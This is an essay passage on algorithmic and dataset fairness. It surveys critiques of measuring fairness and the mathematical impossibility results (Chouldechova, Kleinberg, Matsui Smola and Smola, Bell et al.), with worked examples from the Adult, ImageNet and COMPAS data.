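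Wallach and colleagues add that people can test definitions as well as measures. In their example, researchers define text that demeans a social group by listing patterns such as comparing its members to animals. If a colleague notices that the list leaves out common slurs, the researchers have good reason to revise the definition. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a formula that omits justice can't capture any understanding of fairness that depends on justice, and is unlikely to help remedy past injustices. So someone who wants to remedy them has reason to reject definitions that only compare rates.

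Two recent papers suggest ways to write the definitions. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) proposes starting from a philosophical principle, fair equality of chances. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) describes using AI to turn a broad concept such as fairness into a structured specification, with a worksheet for checking the result. It also acknowledges that such concepts have several reasonable definitions, which vary with the context and the people involved.

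This view is a good answer to the objection that definitions of fairness are arbitrary, since some turn out to be incomplete or to contradict the aims of the people who wrote them. It is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a dataset. The hospital, its patients and its insurer could each define fairness clearly, measure it validly and reach different conclusions about the same records, so somebody would still have to decide whose definition to use.

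## The view that some kinds of fairness cannot be measured

People who hold a fifth view doubt that any number could capture everything that matters about the fairness of the hospital's records, even if the hospital, its patients and its insurer agreed on a definition. One example is ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million photographs that researchers use to train image-recognition models. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that its labels for people included racial and sexual slurs. If a curator had given each slur equal numbers of photos of men and women, and annotators had agreed on every label, ImageNet would have scored well on balance and reliability but would still have attached slurs to photos of real people.

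Critics of measurement make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some kinds of fairness, such as respect, have no agreed scale. The second is that fairness depends partly on how people made a dataset, including whether the people in it consented, which the data don't show. The third is that measuring some things harms the people involved. All three claims draw on a more general argument about where fairness is found.

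### Fairness as a property of institutions

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, so calling a piece of software fair is a category error. They attribute this error to abstraction, the habit in computer science of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. For example, the developers of a tool that scores defendants' risk might guarantee that racial disparities in its scores stay below a certain size. But judges don't always follow the scores, and if they depart from them more often for one group, the guarantee fails even though the software hasn't changed. A dataset is even further from the judge's decision, because someone first has to train a model on it.

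Selbst and colleagues also think that formulas leave out essential parts of fairness. Fairness can depend on procedure. An American employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, although she loses her job either way. Fairness is also open to dispute, and societies change their views of it through elections, court cases and campaigns. Anyone who builds one definition into software takes a side in those disputes, which Selbst and colleagues consider undemocratic without an open process.

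*The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) objects that statistical criteria only compare groups, and so ignore what people are owed regardless of how anyone else is treated. A tool that wrongly labelled 40% of harmless defendants "high risk" in every group would pass a comparison of those errors, but jailing people because of it would still be unjust. This is a good objection to relying on comparisons, but not to measurement in general, since the 40% error rate is itself a measurement. Green and Hu also ask whether the tool serves a just purpose, which is harder to answer with any error rate.

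*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) contrasts formal equality, which means treating similar people alike at the moment of decision, with substantive equality, which means reducing the social hierarchies that made people's situations different. Green imagines a tool that predicts reoffending perfectly and so satisfies both separation and sufficiency. But Green argues that past and present discrimination has put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so using the tool would lead to a larger share of Black defendants being jailed before trial, in effect punishing them for conditions they should never have faced.

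The "impossibility" in Green's title refers to a proof that an imperfect model can't satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. Green accepts the proof but thinks the dilemma seems inescapable only if people treat everything outside the decision as fixed. Reformers could instead reduce the differences that exist before the decision, or make an unfavourable decision less harmful. In college admissions, that could mean funding schools more equally and creating more good careers for people without degrees.

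This seems right as advice about reform, and it explains why a perfectly accurate dataset could still contribute to injustice. But Green relies on statistics about education and reoffending to describe that injustice, so the argument doesn't show that the injustice can't be measured.

### Unfairness that builds up slowly

Narayanan (2022), in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, used a simple calculation to show how a dataset could miss serious discrimination. About 7% of the workforce at America's 500 largest companies is Black, but only about 1% of the chief executives are. Suppose it takes 20 years to reach the top, with a performance review every quarter, and managers rate white employees 2.5% higher each time for the same work. If these advantages multiply, the total after 80 reviews is:

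1.025⁸⁰ ≈ 7.2

A bias of 2.5% would therefore be enough to produce a sevenfold gap. Narayanan estimated that an investigator would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect a bias that small. Real promotions are more complicated, and advantages may not multiply so neatly, but the example shows why finding no significant bias in one quarter's reviews would be weak evidence of fairness.

Narayanan calls most datasets "snapshots" because they record one system at one time. In the Adult dataset, for example, the row for a woman who was put at a slight disadvantage at every review would show her low income but not how it came about.

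Researchers can also miss discrimination if they adjust for its effects. Narayanan criticised a study of Uber drivers that found women earned 7% less per hour than men. The study attributed the gap to men's greater experience, faster driving and choice of locations, not to discrimination. But women were also 2.7 times as likely to leave the platform, which the study mentioned without investigating. If harassment drove some of them away, it also reduced women's average experience, so adjusting for experience would hide part of the harm. Adjusting Adult's pay gap for working hours raises the same concern if women worked shorter hours because they had more to do at home.

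Narayanan thought that almost none of the limitations he described were inherent to quantitative research, and he did not conclude that such unfairness is impossible to measure. He praised a study that has followed disadvantaged children and their families for more than 20 years. Data like these could reveal unfairness that builds up too slowly to appear in data from a single point in time.

### Respect has no agreed scale

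In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) complains that research on data and discrimination concentrates more on rights, opportunities and resources than on representational harm, which comes from the way a system portrays people. One of Hoffmann's examples is the degrading results that Google returned for the search "black girls". Someone who loses money can get it back, but Hoffmann thinks that apologies and compensation "ring hollow" after an attack on a person's dignity.

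The slurs in ImageNet are the same kind of harm. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words. In 2009 they removed the categories whose definitions marked them as offensive, but they missed many. In 2019, Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford drew public attention to the labels with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied them to photos people uploaded.

Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to review all 2,832 categories of people and flag every label that might be unsafe. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate the offensiveness of words on a numerical scale, but Yang and colleagues chose not to use one. The students flagged 1,593 labels (56%), which covered about 600,000 images. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these labels were offensive in any context, while the other 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend depending on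 how people used them. The sensitive labels included "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Calling someone a Buddhist is not an insult, but people shouldn't guess a stranger's religion from a photo.

The students' count and a survey of how many people find a word offensive are both measurements, but there is no agreed way to turn these numbers into an amount of disrespect. Yang and colleagues cited research in which people's ratings depended on their gender and race, and on the conversation in which a word appeared. If 95% of respondents found a label harmless and the 5% it described found it degrading, the average would be a poor guide to whether to keep the label. It is also unclear whether removing ten mildly insulting labels would make up for keeping one slur.

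People can sometimes compare things that seem to have no common scale. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. The researchers used the answers to weigh public safety against liberty, and concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone before trial. A similar survey could measure how much money people would accept for having a slur attached to their photo, but a person who accepted 100 dollars might still be right to feel insulted.

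ImageNet therefore shows that measures of respect are incomplete. It doesn't prove that people could never agree on a scale, and the team was able to act without one. According to ImageNet's website, the team eventually removed 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset, including many that were inoffensive but hard to recognise in a picture, such as "philanthropist".

Narayanan also thinks some hiring tests demean applicants, even if the scores are equal across races and sexes. Some employers make applicants record answers for software to assess, or play a game in which they pop virtual balloons, although neither task has much to do with the job. Employers use such tests mainly for low-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The usual fairness criteria miss this inequality because they apply to one hiring system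 at a time. A survey across occupations could measure who has to take the tests, though not how demeaning they are.

### How people made the dataset

Suppose two companies publish identical files of 10,000 accurately labeled portraits. One asked everyone pictured for permission and paid its annotators well, while the other copied the photos without asking and paid its annotators almost nothing. Every formula would give both files the same score, as with the two employers whose hiring records were identical. But here the unfair process left no errors in the labels, so a model trained on either file could work equally well for everyone.

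Questions like these arise for ImageNet. Its creators found the photos through search engines and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. The workers could decide whether a photo matched a category, but the categories came from WordNet. Many people also appear by chance in photos of other things. The team later made a version of ImageNet's best-known part in which faces are blurred, which protects people's privacy but doesn't involve asking their permission.

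This kind of fairness therefore cannot be measured from the dataset alone, but much of it is easy to measure with other records. An auditor could calculate the annotators' hourly pay from invoices, or count how many people signed a consent form. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) includes four quantitative measures of procedural fairness in a table of 20 fairness measures. But these four concern how a model reaches its decisions, so they would not show whether anyone had consented to being in the training data.

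A datasheet suits information about procedure better than a score does, because it can explain what happened and why. Google's *Offer Explanations of Fairness*, part of its guidance on documenting datasets, recommends describing fairness in the context of real uses, including uses for which the data are unsuitable. It also recommends telling readers about biases that nobody can fix. A datasheet for Adult could record who chose the $50,000 threshold and why, note that people gave their answers for a government survey, and include a warning to employers not to use the labels to set salaries. Readers could then object to a particular choice, which they couldn't do if they had only a ratio of 0.36.

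In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) warns that documentation can also hide choices. Creators build datasets by trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy series of steps, so readers never learn the alternatives. One of Orr's examples is OpenAI's disclosure under a Californian law, which lists broad sources such as public websites and licensed data but gives no way to judge how the data might affect particular groups. Recording decisions as people make them, including the options they reject, would help. Even then, signed forms and hourly wages don't establish whether people consented freely or were paid fairly.

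### When measuring does harm

Yang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge the apparent gender, skin colour and age group of people in ImageNet's photos, to find out whether the dataset represented people equally. The choices for gender were "Male", "Female" and "Unsure". "Unsure" covered both unclear images and people whose appearance didn't fit the other two choices, so anyone using the results to check how well ImageNet represented those people could not separate them from the unclear images.

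Hoffmann thinks that categories like these can harm people as well as describe them badly. Hoffmann draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who studied lawsuits by Black women in the United States. Courts compared the women with Black men to look for racial discrimination and with white women to look for sex discrimination, and often found neither. The women lost partly because of how the law divided people up. A dataset measure that treats sex and race separately can fail in the same way. Calculating the measure for every combination of the two would help, but Hoffmann objects that this still takes the categories for granted. In another essay, Hoffmann borrows the term "administrative violence" for the harm that states do through laws and schemes that sort and define people.

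Yang and colleagues decided it would be unethical to release their labels for individual photos. Instead, they planned a website where users could request a set of images with a chosen mix of genders, skin colours or ages. They still published the overall distribution, which showed that some groups were underrepresented. Measurement was possible here, but publishing all of it would have been unwise. The compromise seems sensible, although strangers still had to classify people who had no chance to describe themselves.

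Avoiding such classifications also has a drawback. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* describes how companies' legal and policy teams often advise against collecting demographic data unless the law requires it. Companies then put privacy ahead of fairness and may never find out that their product works badly for one group.

Measurement can also do harm by distracting people from what they haven't measured. Green and Hu discuss judges, who are supposed to consider rehabilitation, deterrence and just punishment, as well as preventing further crimes. Only the risk of further crimes has data good enough for machine learning. A judge who sees a risk score may give more weight to preventing crime, which amounts to a policy change nobody voted for. Narayanan describes a similar problem in hiring. Companies advertise that their software has passed tests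 for bias but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent tests of whether it works. Software that gave applicants random scores would usually pass a test for disparate impact but be useless for choosing employees.

These are reasons not to judge a dataset's fairness by one score alone, but they don't justify giving up on measuring bias. The evidence that measurement prevents deeper reform is weak. Narayanan acknowledges that many scholars assume small improvements prevent it, but says this is hard to test.

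### The cost of not counting

People can easily ignore unfairness that nobody has counted. Critics had long said that tools like COMPAS harmed Black defendants, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica measured the errors and found that 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Narayanan believes that the investigation hugely influenced researchers and policymakers because of these numbers. He also thinks that if critics gave up quantitative work, they would leave it to companies and researchers who think less carefully about its limits.

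Partial measures have also led organisations to change or drop software. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening job applications after finding that it was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan counts these as successes for the movement to make algorithms fairer, but says there have been surprisingly few. He thinks that in most cases the problem was a failing institution, the lack of any way to appeal or a political disagreement, none of which a better score would fix.

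Bian and You instead conclude from the weaknesses of existing measures that researchers need better ones. They note that most formulas handle only one protected attribute, usually with two values. They also cite evidence that people absorb biases from AI systems and amplify them, so a small undetected bias can grow. Their proposal would help with combinations of attributes such as race and sex, but it wouldn't provide a way to measure respect or show whether people had consented.

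Many of the critics still want to use numbers, but for a narrower purpose. Selbst and colleagues say that avoiding their "formalism trap" doesn't require rejecting mathematics, because different formulas can address the concerns of different groups. ImageNet's history supports this limited use of numbers. People could tell without counting that a slur was the wrong label for a person, but the count of 1,593 showed that the slurs were part of a much larger problem.

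## Whether the definitions conflict, and by how much

Each measure covers only a narrow part of fairness, and reporting several solves this only if a dataset, or a model trained on it, can do well on all of them at once. Often it can't, because the measures conflict mathematically in ways that better engineering can't fix. Some of these conflicts force much larger trade-offs than others.

### Representativeness, balance and label parity

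People may want a dataset like Adult to be representative of its reference population, to have equal numbers of men and women (balance), or to have the same base rate for both sexes (label parity).

Suppose the reference population is American earners in 1994, and high incomes were more common among men. A dataset matches that population only if it has the same share of each combination of sex and income. Those shares determine the base rates, so a matching dataset's base rates must be as unequal as the population's. A dataset can both match a population and have label parity only if sex and income are unrelated in that population.

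A developer could still force label parity on Adult. Deleting about 4,800 of the 6,662 high-earning men from the training records would leave 1,859 high earners among 16,987 men. That is 10.9%, the same as for women, so the disparate impact ratio would be 1. Every remaining row would be as accurate as before, but the table would understate the share of people earning over $50,000, at one in nine instead of one in four. Relabeling 2,114 women as high earners would also achieve parity, but it would put a false income in each of those rows.

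Copying women's records to balance the table would leave the ratio at 0.36, but it would lower the overall base rate from 24.1% to 20.8%, because women would make up half the table. A dataset can be both balanced and representative only if the groups are the same size in the reference population.

Sampling error does not explain the low ratio, for which *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) gives an interval of 0.34 to 0.39. Incomes also differ by race. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), 25.4% of the white people in the full Adult dataset have high incomes, compared with 15.3% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.60. A developer who had equalised the rates for men and women would still have this gap, and deleting the records of high-earning white people to close it could make the rates for men and women unequal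 again.

Forcing parity may not remove the underlying disparity either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to matched applicants.

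### Why test data pull towards balance

The case for balance is strongest for evaluation data, because a test can detect unequal performance only if it includes enough people from each group. The standard error of a measured accuracy a on n items is:

standard error = √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for both groups and the test has 1,000 items.

| Items from each group | Standard error, first group | Standard error, second group | Standard error of the gap |
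|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 950 | 4.2 points | 1.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 500 and 500 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |

A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before anyone can rule out chance. That threshold is nearly nine points for a test with 50 items from the first group, and less than four points for a test split equally between the groups. A model that was really six points worse for the first group would probably pass the test with 50 items and fail the one with the equal split.

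If the first group makes up only 5% of the population, average accuracy on the balanced test doesn't represent accuracy across the population, because the test gives both groups equal weight. A developer who knows the population's shares can correct this by weighting the two groups' accuracies by 5% and 95%. The standard error of overall accuracy would then be about 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 for a test that matched the population. This loss of precision is small relative to the improvement in the comparison between groups.

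Reweighting cannot reconcile representativeness with label parity in the same way. Any weights that equalised the shares of men and women in Adult who earn over $50,000 would make its incomes unrepresentative.

### The same dispute in the 1970s

Conflicts between fairness criteria for models are older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and federally funded universities, people began to ask whether the tests these institutions used were fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the attempts to answer that question mathematically.

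T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, proposed in the 1960s that a test is biased if predictions made with the same formula for everyone are consistently too high or too low for one group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of this bias against Black students. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed instead that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number in that group who would succeed.

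Richard Darlington put the rival definitions on one scale the same year, by working out how strongly each allowed test scores to correlate with group membership. For example, suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later success, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it. If all three follow a normal distribution, the definitions require:

| Definition | Required correlation between group and score | Closest modern criterion |
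|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | None in common use |
| Group has no link to score among equally successful people | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Separation |
| Group has no link to score at all | 0 | Independence |

A test can meet only one of the four definitions. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group. By 1976, researchers had also considered the criteria that computer scientists now call equal opportunity and separation.

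Research on the definitions then almost stopped, which Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute partly to the lack of any clear way to choose between them. Several of the researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values, which could not be derived from statistics. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal opportunity in 1973, wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had not produced an analysis that could unequivocally show whether a test was fair.

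### COMPAS and the arithmetic of errors

The dispute started again in 2016 over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to its higher rate of false high-risk labels for Black defendants, and found that Black defendants who reoffended were about half as likely as white ones to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its labels meant the same in both groups, and both sides had described the data correctly.

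Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right with an equation that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

- p is the group's base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model identifies.
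- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to be positive.

The equation comes from counting people. Suppose a model trained on Adult has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6 for both sexes. Adult has 6,662 high-earning men, so the model correctly identifies 3,997 of them. These are 70% of its positive predictions for men, so the other 30%, or 1,713 predictions, are wrong. Adult has 15,128 men without high incomes, so their false positive rate is 11.3%. The same calculation for women gives 707 correct positive predictions and 303 wrong ones. With 9,592 women without high incomes, their false positive rate is 3.2%.

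The numbers are realistic. This imaginary model would be correct for 84% of people overall and 93% of women, and *Retiring Adult* reports 85% and 92.7% for a standard model.

Raising the women's false positive rate to 11.3% to match the men's, while still finding 60% of the high-earning women, would reduce the women's PPV from 70% to 39%. Lowering the men's rate to 3.2% to match the women's, without changing the men's PPV, would mean finding only 17% of the high-earning men.

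The same model also violates independence, because it predicts high incomes for 26.2% of men and 9.4% of women. The women's rate is 0.36 times the men's, the same ratio as in Adult's labels. The ratios match because the share of a group that receives positive predictions is p × TPR ÷ PPV, where p is the group's base rate. If TPR and PPV are equal across groups, the ratio of these shares equals the ratio of the base rates.

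Whether a false positive helps or harms someone depends on the use. A lender who overestimates an applicant's income helps the applicant, at least at first, whereas a court may jail a defendant because of a mistaken high-risk label. Chouldechova showed that if the label adds a fixed time to a sentence, the average difference between groups is that time multiplied by the gap in how often they receive the label. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received the label, so if it added 12 months, it would lengthen the Black defendants' sentences by an average of 2.6 months more than the white defendants'.

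In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Taking those figures at face value, equal PPV and equal TPR would have made the Black defendants' false positive rate about 1.6 times the white defendants' rate. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because COMPAS identified a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe therefore could not have equalized both error rates while keeping PPV equal, but the gap in false positive rates did not have to be that large.

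### What each pair of criteria leaves possible

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other score.
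2. Balance for the positive class: people with the positive outcome have the same average score in every group.
3. Balance for the negative class: people with the negative outcome have the same average score in every group.

A score can meet all three only if it is possible to predict everyone's outcome perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof, which is easy to follow with Adult's numbers. Calibration makes each sex's average score equal to its base rate. Let H be the average score of people with high incomes and L the average score of everyone else. The two balance conditions require H and L to be the same for both sexes, so:

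men: 0.306 = 0.306 H + 0.694 L

women: 0.109 = 0.109 H + 0.891 L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives H − L = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so H must be 1 and L must be 0, which means the score is always right. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be identical and would not force this conclusion.

Matsui Smola and Smola also worked out what remains possible for each pair of the three basic criteria when base rates differ:

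| Pair of criteria | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that are useless for predicting the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that identify every outcome perfectly |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the first row with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers. In each group, the bank selects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. This satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but it is no better than selecting applicants at random.

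If the bank's selection were informative, independence would fail by a predictable amount. When error rates are equal across groups:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

A bank that selected 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not would select 33% of the experienced workers and 17% of the young ones, a gap of 16 points. As the bank got better at predicting who would repay, this gap would approach the 23-point gap in repayment. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking base rates before relying on independence as a test of fairness.

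Chouldechova's result has an exception that the table doesn't. Suppose a model trained on Adult made no false positives and correctly identified 60% of the high earners of each sex. Its true positive rate, false positive rate and PPV would be the same for both sexes. Sufficiency would still fail, because 15% of the negative predictions for men would be wrong, compared with only 5% for women.

Perfect prediction, the other way to avoid the conflict, is rarely possible for outcomes such as a person's income or future crimes. Even where a perfect rule exists, a learner may not find it. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues that small groups are harder to learn about from limited data, so disparities can arise even if every label is correct. This reasoning is plausible, but the formal result is weaker than it sounds. It shows that the expected ratio of the two groups' errors is at least 1/4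 in the worst case. Equal errors give a ratio of 1, so that limit alone doesn't rule out equality.

### The Pokémon theorem

These proofs concern particular combinations of criteria, but Matsui Smola and Smola's Pokémon theorem applies to any finite list. If the data of two groups differ in any way, satisfying every criterion on the list cannot show that the groups are the same, because there is always another criterion that the data violate. Unlike the earlier results, this holds even when base rates are equal.

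The criteria in the theorem compare averages, and groups with equal averages can still differ. For example, if everyone in one group is 40 years old, while half of another group is 30 and the other half 50, both groups have an average age of 40. A second check, on how widely the ages are spread, would reveal the difference, but other groups could pass both checks and still differ in some other way.

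However many checks are on the list, a group can be changed without failing any of them. Suppose there are m checks, and someone adjusts the shares of m + 2 types of people in one group. The adjustments must leave all m averages unchanged, and the shares must still add up to 100%. That gives m + 1 equations with m + 2 unknowns, so there is always a change that satisfies them all. For any two groups that differ, Matsui Smola and Smola also construct a check that detects the difference by giving higher values to the types of people who are more common in one group.

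A short list of criteria can catch most of the difference between two groups if someone already knows which features differ most. Matsui Smola and Smola measured the squared distance between the data of men and women in the Adult dataset. The 12 best criteria left 10% of it undetected and the 29 best left 1%, but these criteria were mathematical patterns that nobody would write into a policy. When they compared the average of each feature instead, they needed 34 features to get down to 10% if they followed the order of the columns, but only four if they started with the feature that differed most.

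The second part of their paper concerns cleaning the data instead of checking the model. Someone might try to remove information about sex from Adult's features so thoroughly that every model built on them satisfies both independence and separation. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ, such features would also lose all their power to predict income. For yes-or-no decisions, they found a limit on how much predictive power can survive if the criteria hold only approximately:

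TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

The larger gap in error rates is the gap between the groups' true positive rates (TPR) or the gap between their false positive rates (FPR), whichever is bigger. With Adult's base rates, a decision rule with a TPR 50 points above its FPR has at least 9.8 points of unfairness in total. If the base rates differed by only two points, the total could be as low as one point.

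The limit can be reached up to a point that depends on the data, but most of the existing methods that Matsui Smola and Smola tested fell well short of it. They could have been fairer with the same predictive power.

### Is every difference unfair?

Matsui Smola and Smola use "residual unfairness" for any difference between the groups' data that remains after the checks. This definition is very broad. The men and women in the Adult dataset would count as unfairly different merely because some men are recorded as "Husband" and some women as "Wife". A hospital's records would count as unfair because women get breast cancer more often than men.

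The reason for such a broad definition is that any difference between groups could help a later user treat them differently. For example, an employer could reject everyone recorded as "Wife". In that sense, the distance between the groups measures the opportunity for unequal treatment. It doesn't measure unfair treatment itself, since a lender who never looks at the relationship column doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of it.

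In an appendix, Matsui Smola and Smola concede that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application, and that a finite list can certify some limited classes of criteria. For instance, if a model only adds up points for d features, checking d averages is enough to establish that its average score is the same in both groups.

The theorem also matters little for a single yes-or-no decision with a yes-or-no outcome. Each group then has only four possible combinations of decision and outcome, and three numbers, such as the base rate, TPR and FPR, determine how common each one is. If those three numbers match across groups, the decision satisfies every criterion based only on decisions and outcomes. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a seller who calls a dataset fair in every respect, but a poor reason to distrust an employer who has named three criteria that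 matter for a job and met them.

### Settling for approximate fairness

The impossibility proofs mostly concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let PPV and the two error rates differ slightly between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that were arithmetically possible across a range of base rates. When the rates had to match exactly, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When the rates could differ by up to ten points, they found 199,314. Even with a five-point limit, many combinations were possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

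Adult's gap is 19.6 points, and a tolerance of five points is just enough to rescue the example above:

| | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 55% | 8.1% |
| Women | 70% | 60% | 3.2% |

No column has a gap of more than five points. But a man without a high income would still be about two and a half times as likely as a woman without one to receive a positive prediction. A tolerance that seems small in percentage points can be large compared with the rates, and someone who judged this model by ratios would say it had failed.

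Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, looking in each task for a set of people that a model could select while meeting all three constraints, with a PPV of at most 70%. When the task was to predict employment in New York, where the rates were 44.3% for women and 48.7% for men, they found solutions at every selection size they tried. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones, they found none. Those rates are close to Adult's. They also found none for a Ukrainian language exam, although the rates for girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points, at 4.3% and 10.7%. Low base rates seem to make solutions harder to find.

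The successes also may not carry over to practice, because the search had access to everyone's true outcome. Bell and colleagues point out that if a suitable set of people exists, some function can select it, even if the function just lists their row numbers. An employer doesn't know in advance which applicants will succeed, and a learning algorithm given only the applicants' records might never find that set.

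Bell and colleagues proved that the largest gap in base rates between groups defined by both sex and race is at least as large as the gap for either attribute alone. A tolerance just large enough for men and women in the Adult dataset may therefore be too small for white men and Black women.

This is consistent with the original theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version, in which the smaller the tolerance, the closer the data must be to one of the two exceptions. Bell and colleagues showed that the tolerances people accept in practice are sometimes large enough for a model to approximately satisfy the definitions at the same time.

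### A budget for unfairness

Counting possible models doesn't show how giving way on one criterion affects the others. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answered this with an equation for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For Adult, it would be:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (men's share of high earners − men's share of everyone else)

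Miscalibration is the difference between men's and women's actual rates of high income at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between their average scores for the same outcome. Both are averages weighted toward places where the two sexes overlap. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for high income and 0 otherwise.

In Adult, men are 85.0% of the high earners and 61.2% of everyone else, a difference of 23.8 percentage points. A model that gave everyone a 24.1% chance of a high income would have a mean squared error of 0.183, so its total unfairness would be 0.043. A model with an error of 0.10 would have a total of 0.024. Elzayn and Goldin call this total a budget, because a developer can move unfairness from one side to the other but cannot change the sum without changing the model's accuracy.

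Sacrificing accuracy can reduce one kind of unfairness, but it increases total unfairness, contrary to the common assumption that developers have to sacrifice accuracy to make a model fairer. In experiments with COMPAS data, methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and increase total unfairness. The impossibility theorem also follows from the equation, because total unfairness is zero only if the model makes no errors or the groups have equal base rates.

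However, the total can hide unfairness, because unfairness in one direction cancels out unfairness in the other. A model could overrate women with low incomes, underrate women with high ones and still have an imbalance of zero. Elzayn and Goldin make clear that this is a fact about the arithmetic, not a moral judgement. The budget also leaves out independence. Someone who wants equal selection rates in hiring may reasonably accept a less accurate model to get them, even if the total gets worse.

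The close link with accuracy also depends on the outcome having only two values. If a model predicts an amount, such as income in dollars, improving its accuracy can sometimes increase the total, and the impossibility theorem can fail. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model is given only whether a person is in the upper or lower half, and predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, outcomes are unrelated to group. The two groups' average outcomes differ (0.70 and 0.30) and the model is far from perfect, yet its predictions are calibrated within both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

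Real incomes are unlikely to be as neat as this example. Elzayn and Goldin also proved that the impossibility returns when a group's share of the population rises or falls steadily as the outcome increases and average predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do. The example breaks the second condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as soon as the outcome passes 0.5. Still, the example suggests that some of the conflict in Adult may come from reducing incomes to a yes-or-no label at 50,000 dollars.

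### When people respond to the rule

All of these results treat base rates as fixed, but people sometimes change their behaviour when they know how an institution will judge them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, used this to make equal error rates compatible with equal PPV. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying taxes honestly. Complying has a cost, and it makes a favourable decision more likely. A person complies if:

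cost of complying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates, then adjust the stakes (what a favourable decision is worth to the person) until both groups comply at the same rate. The base rates are then equal, so the definitions no longer conflict.

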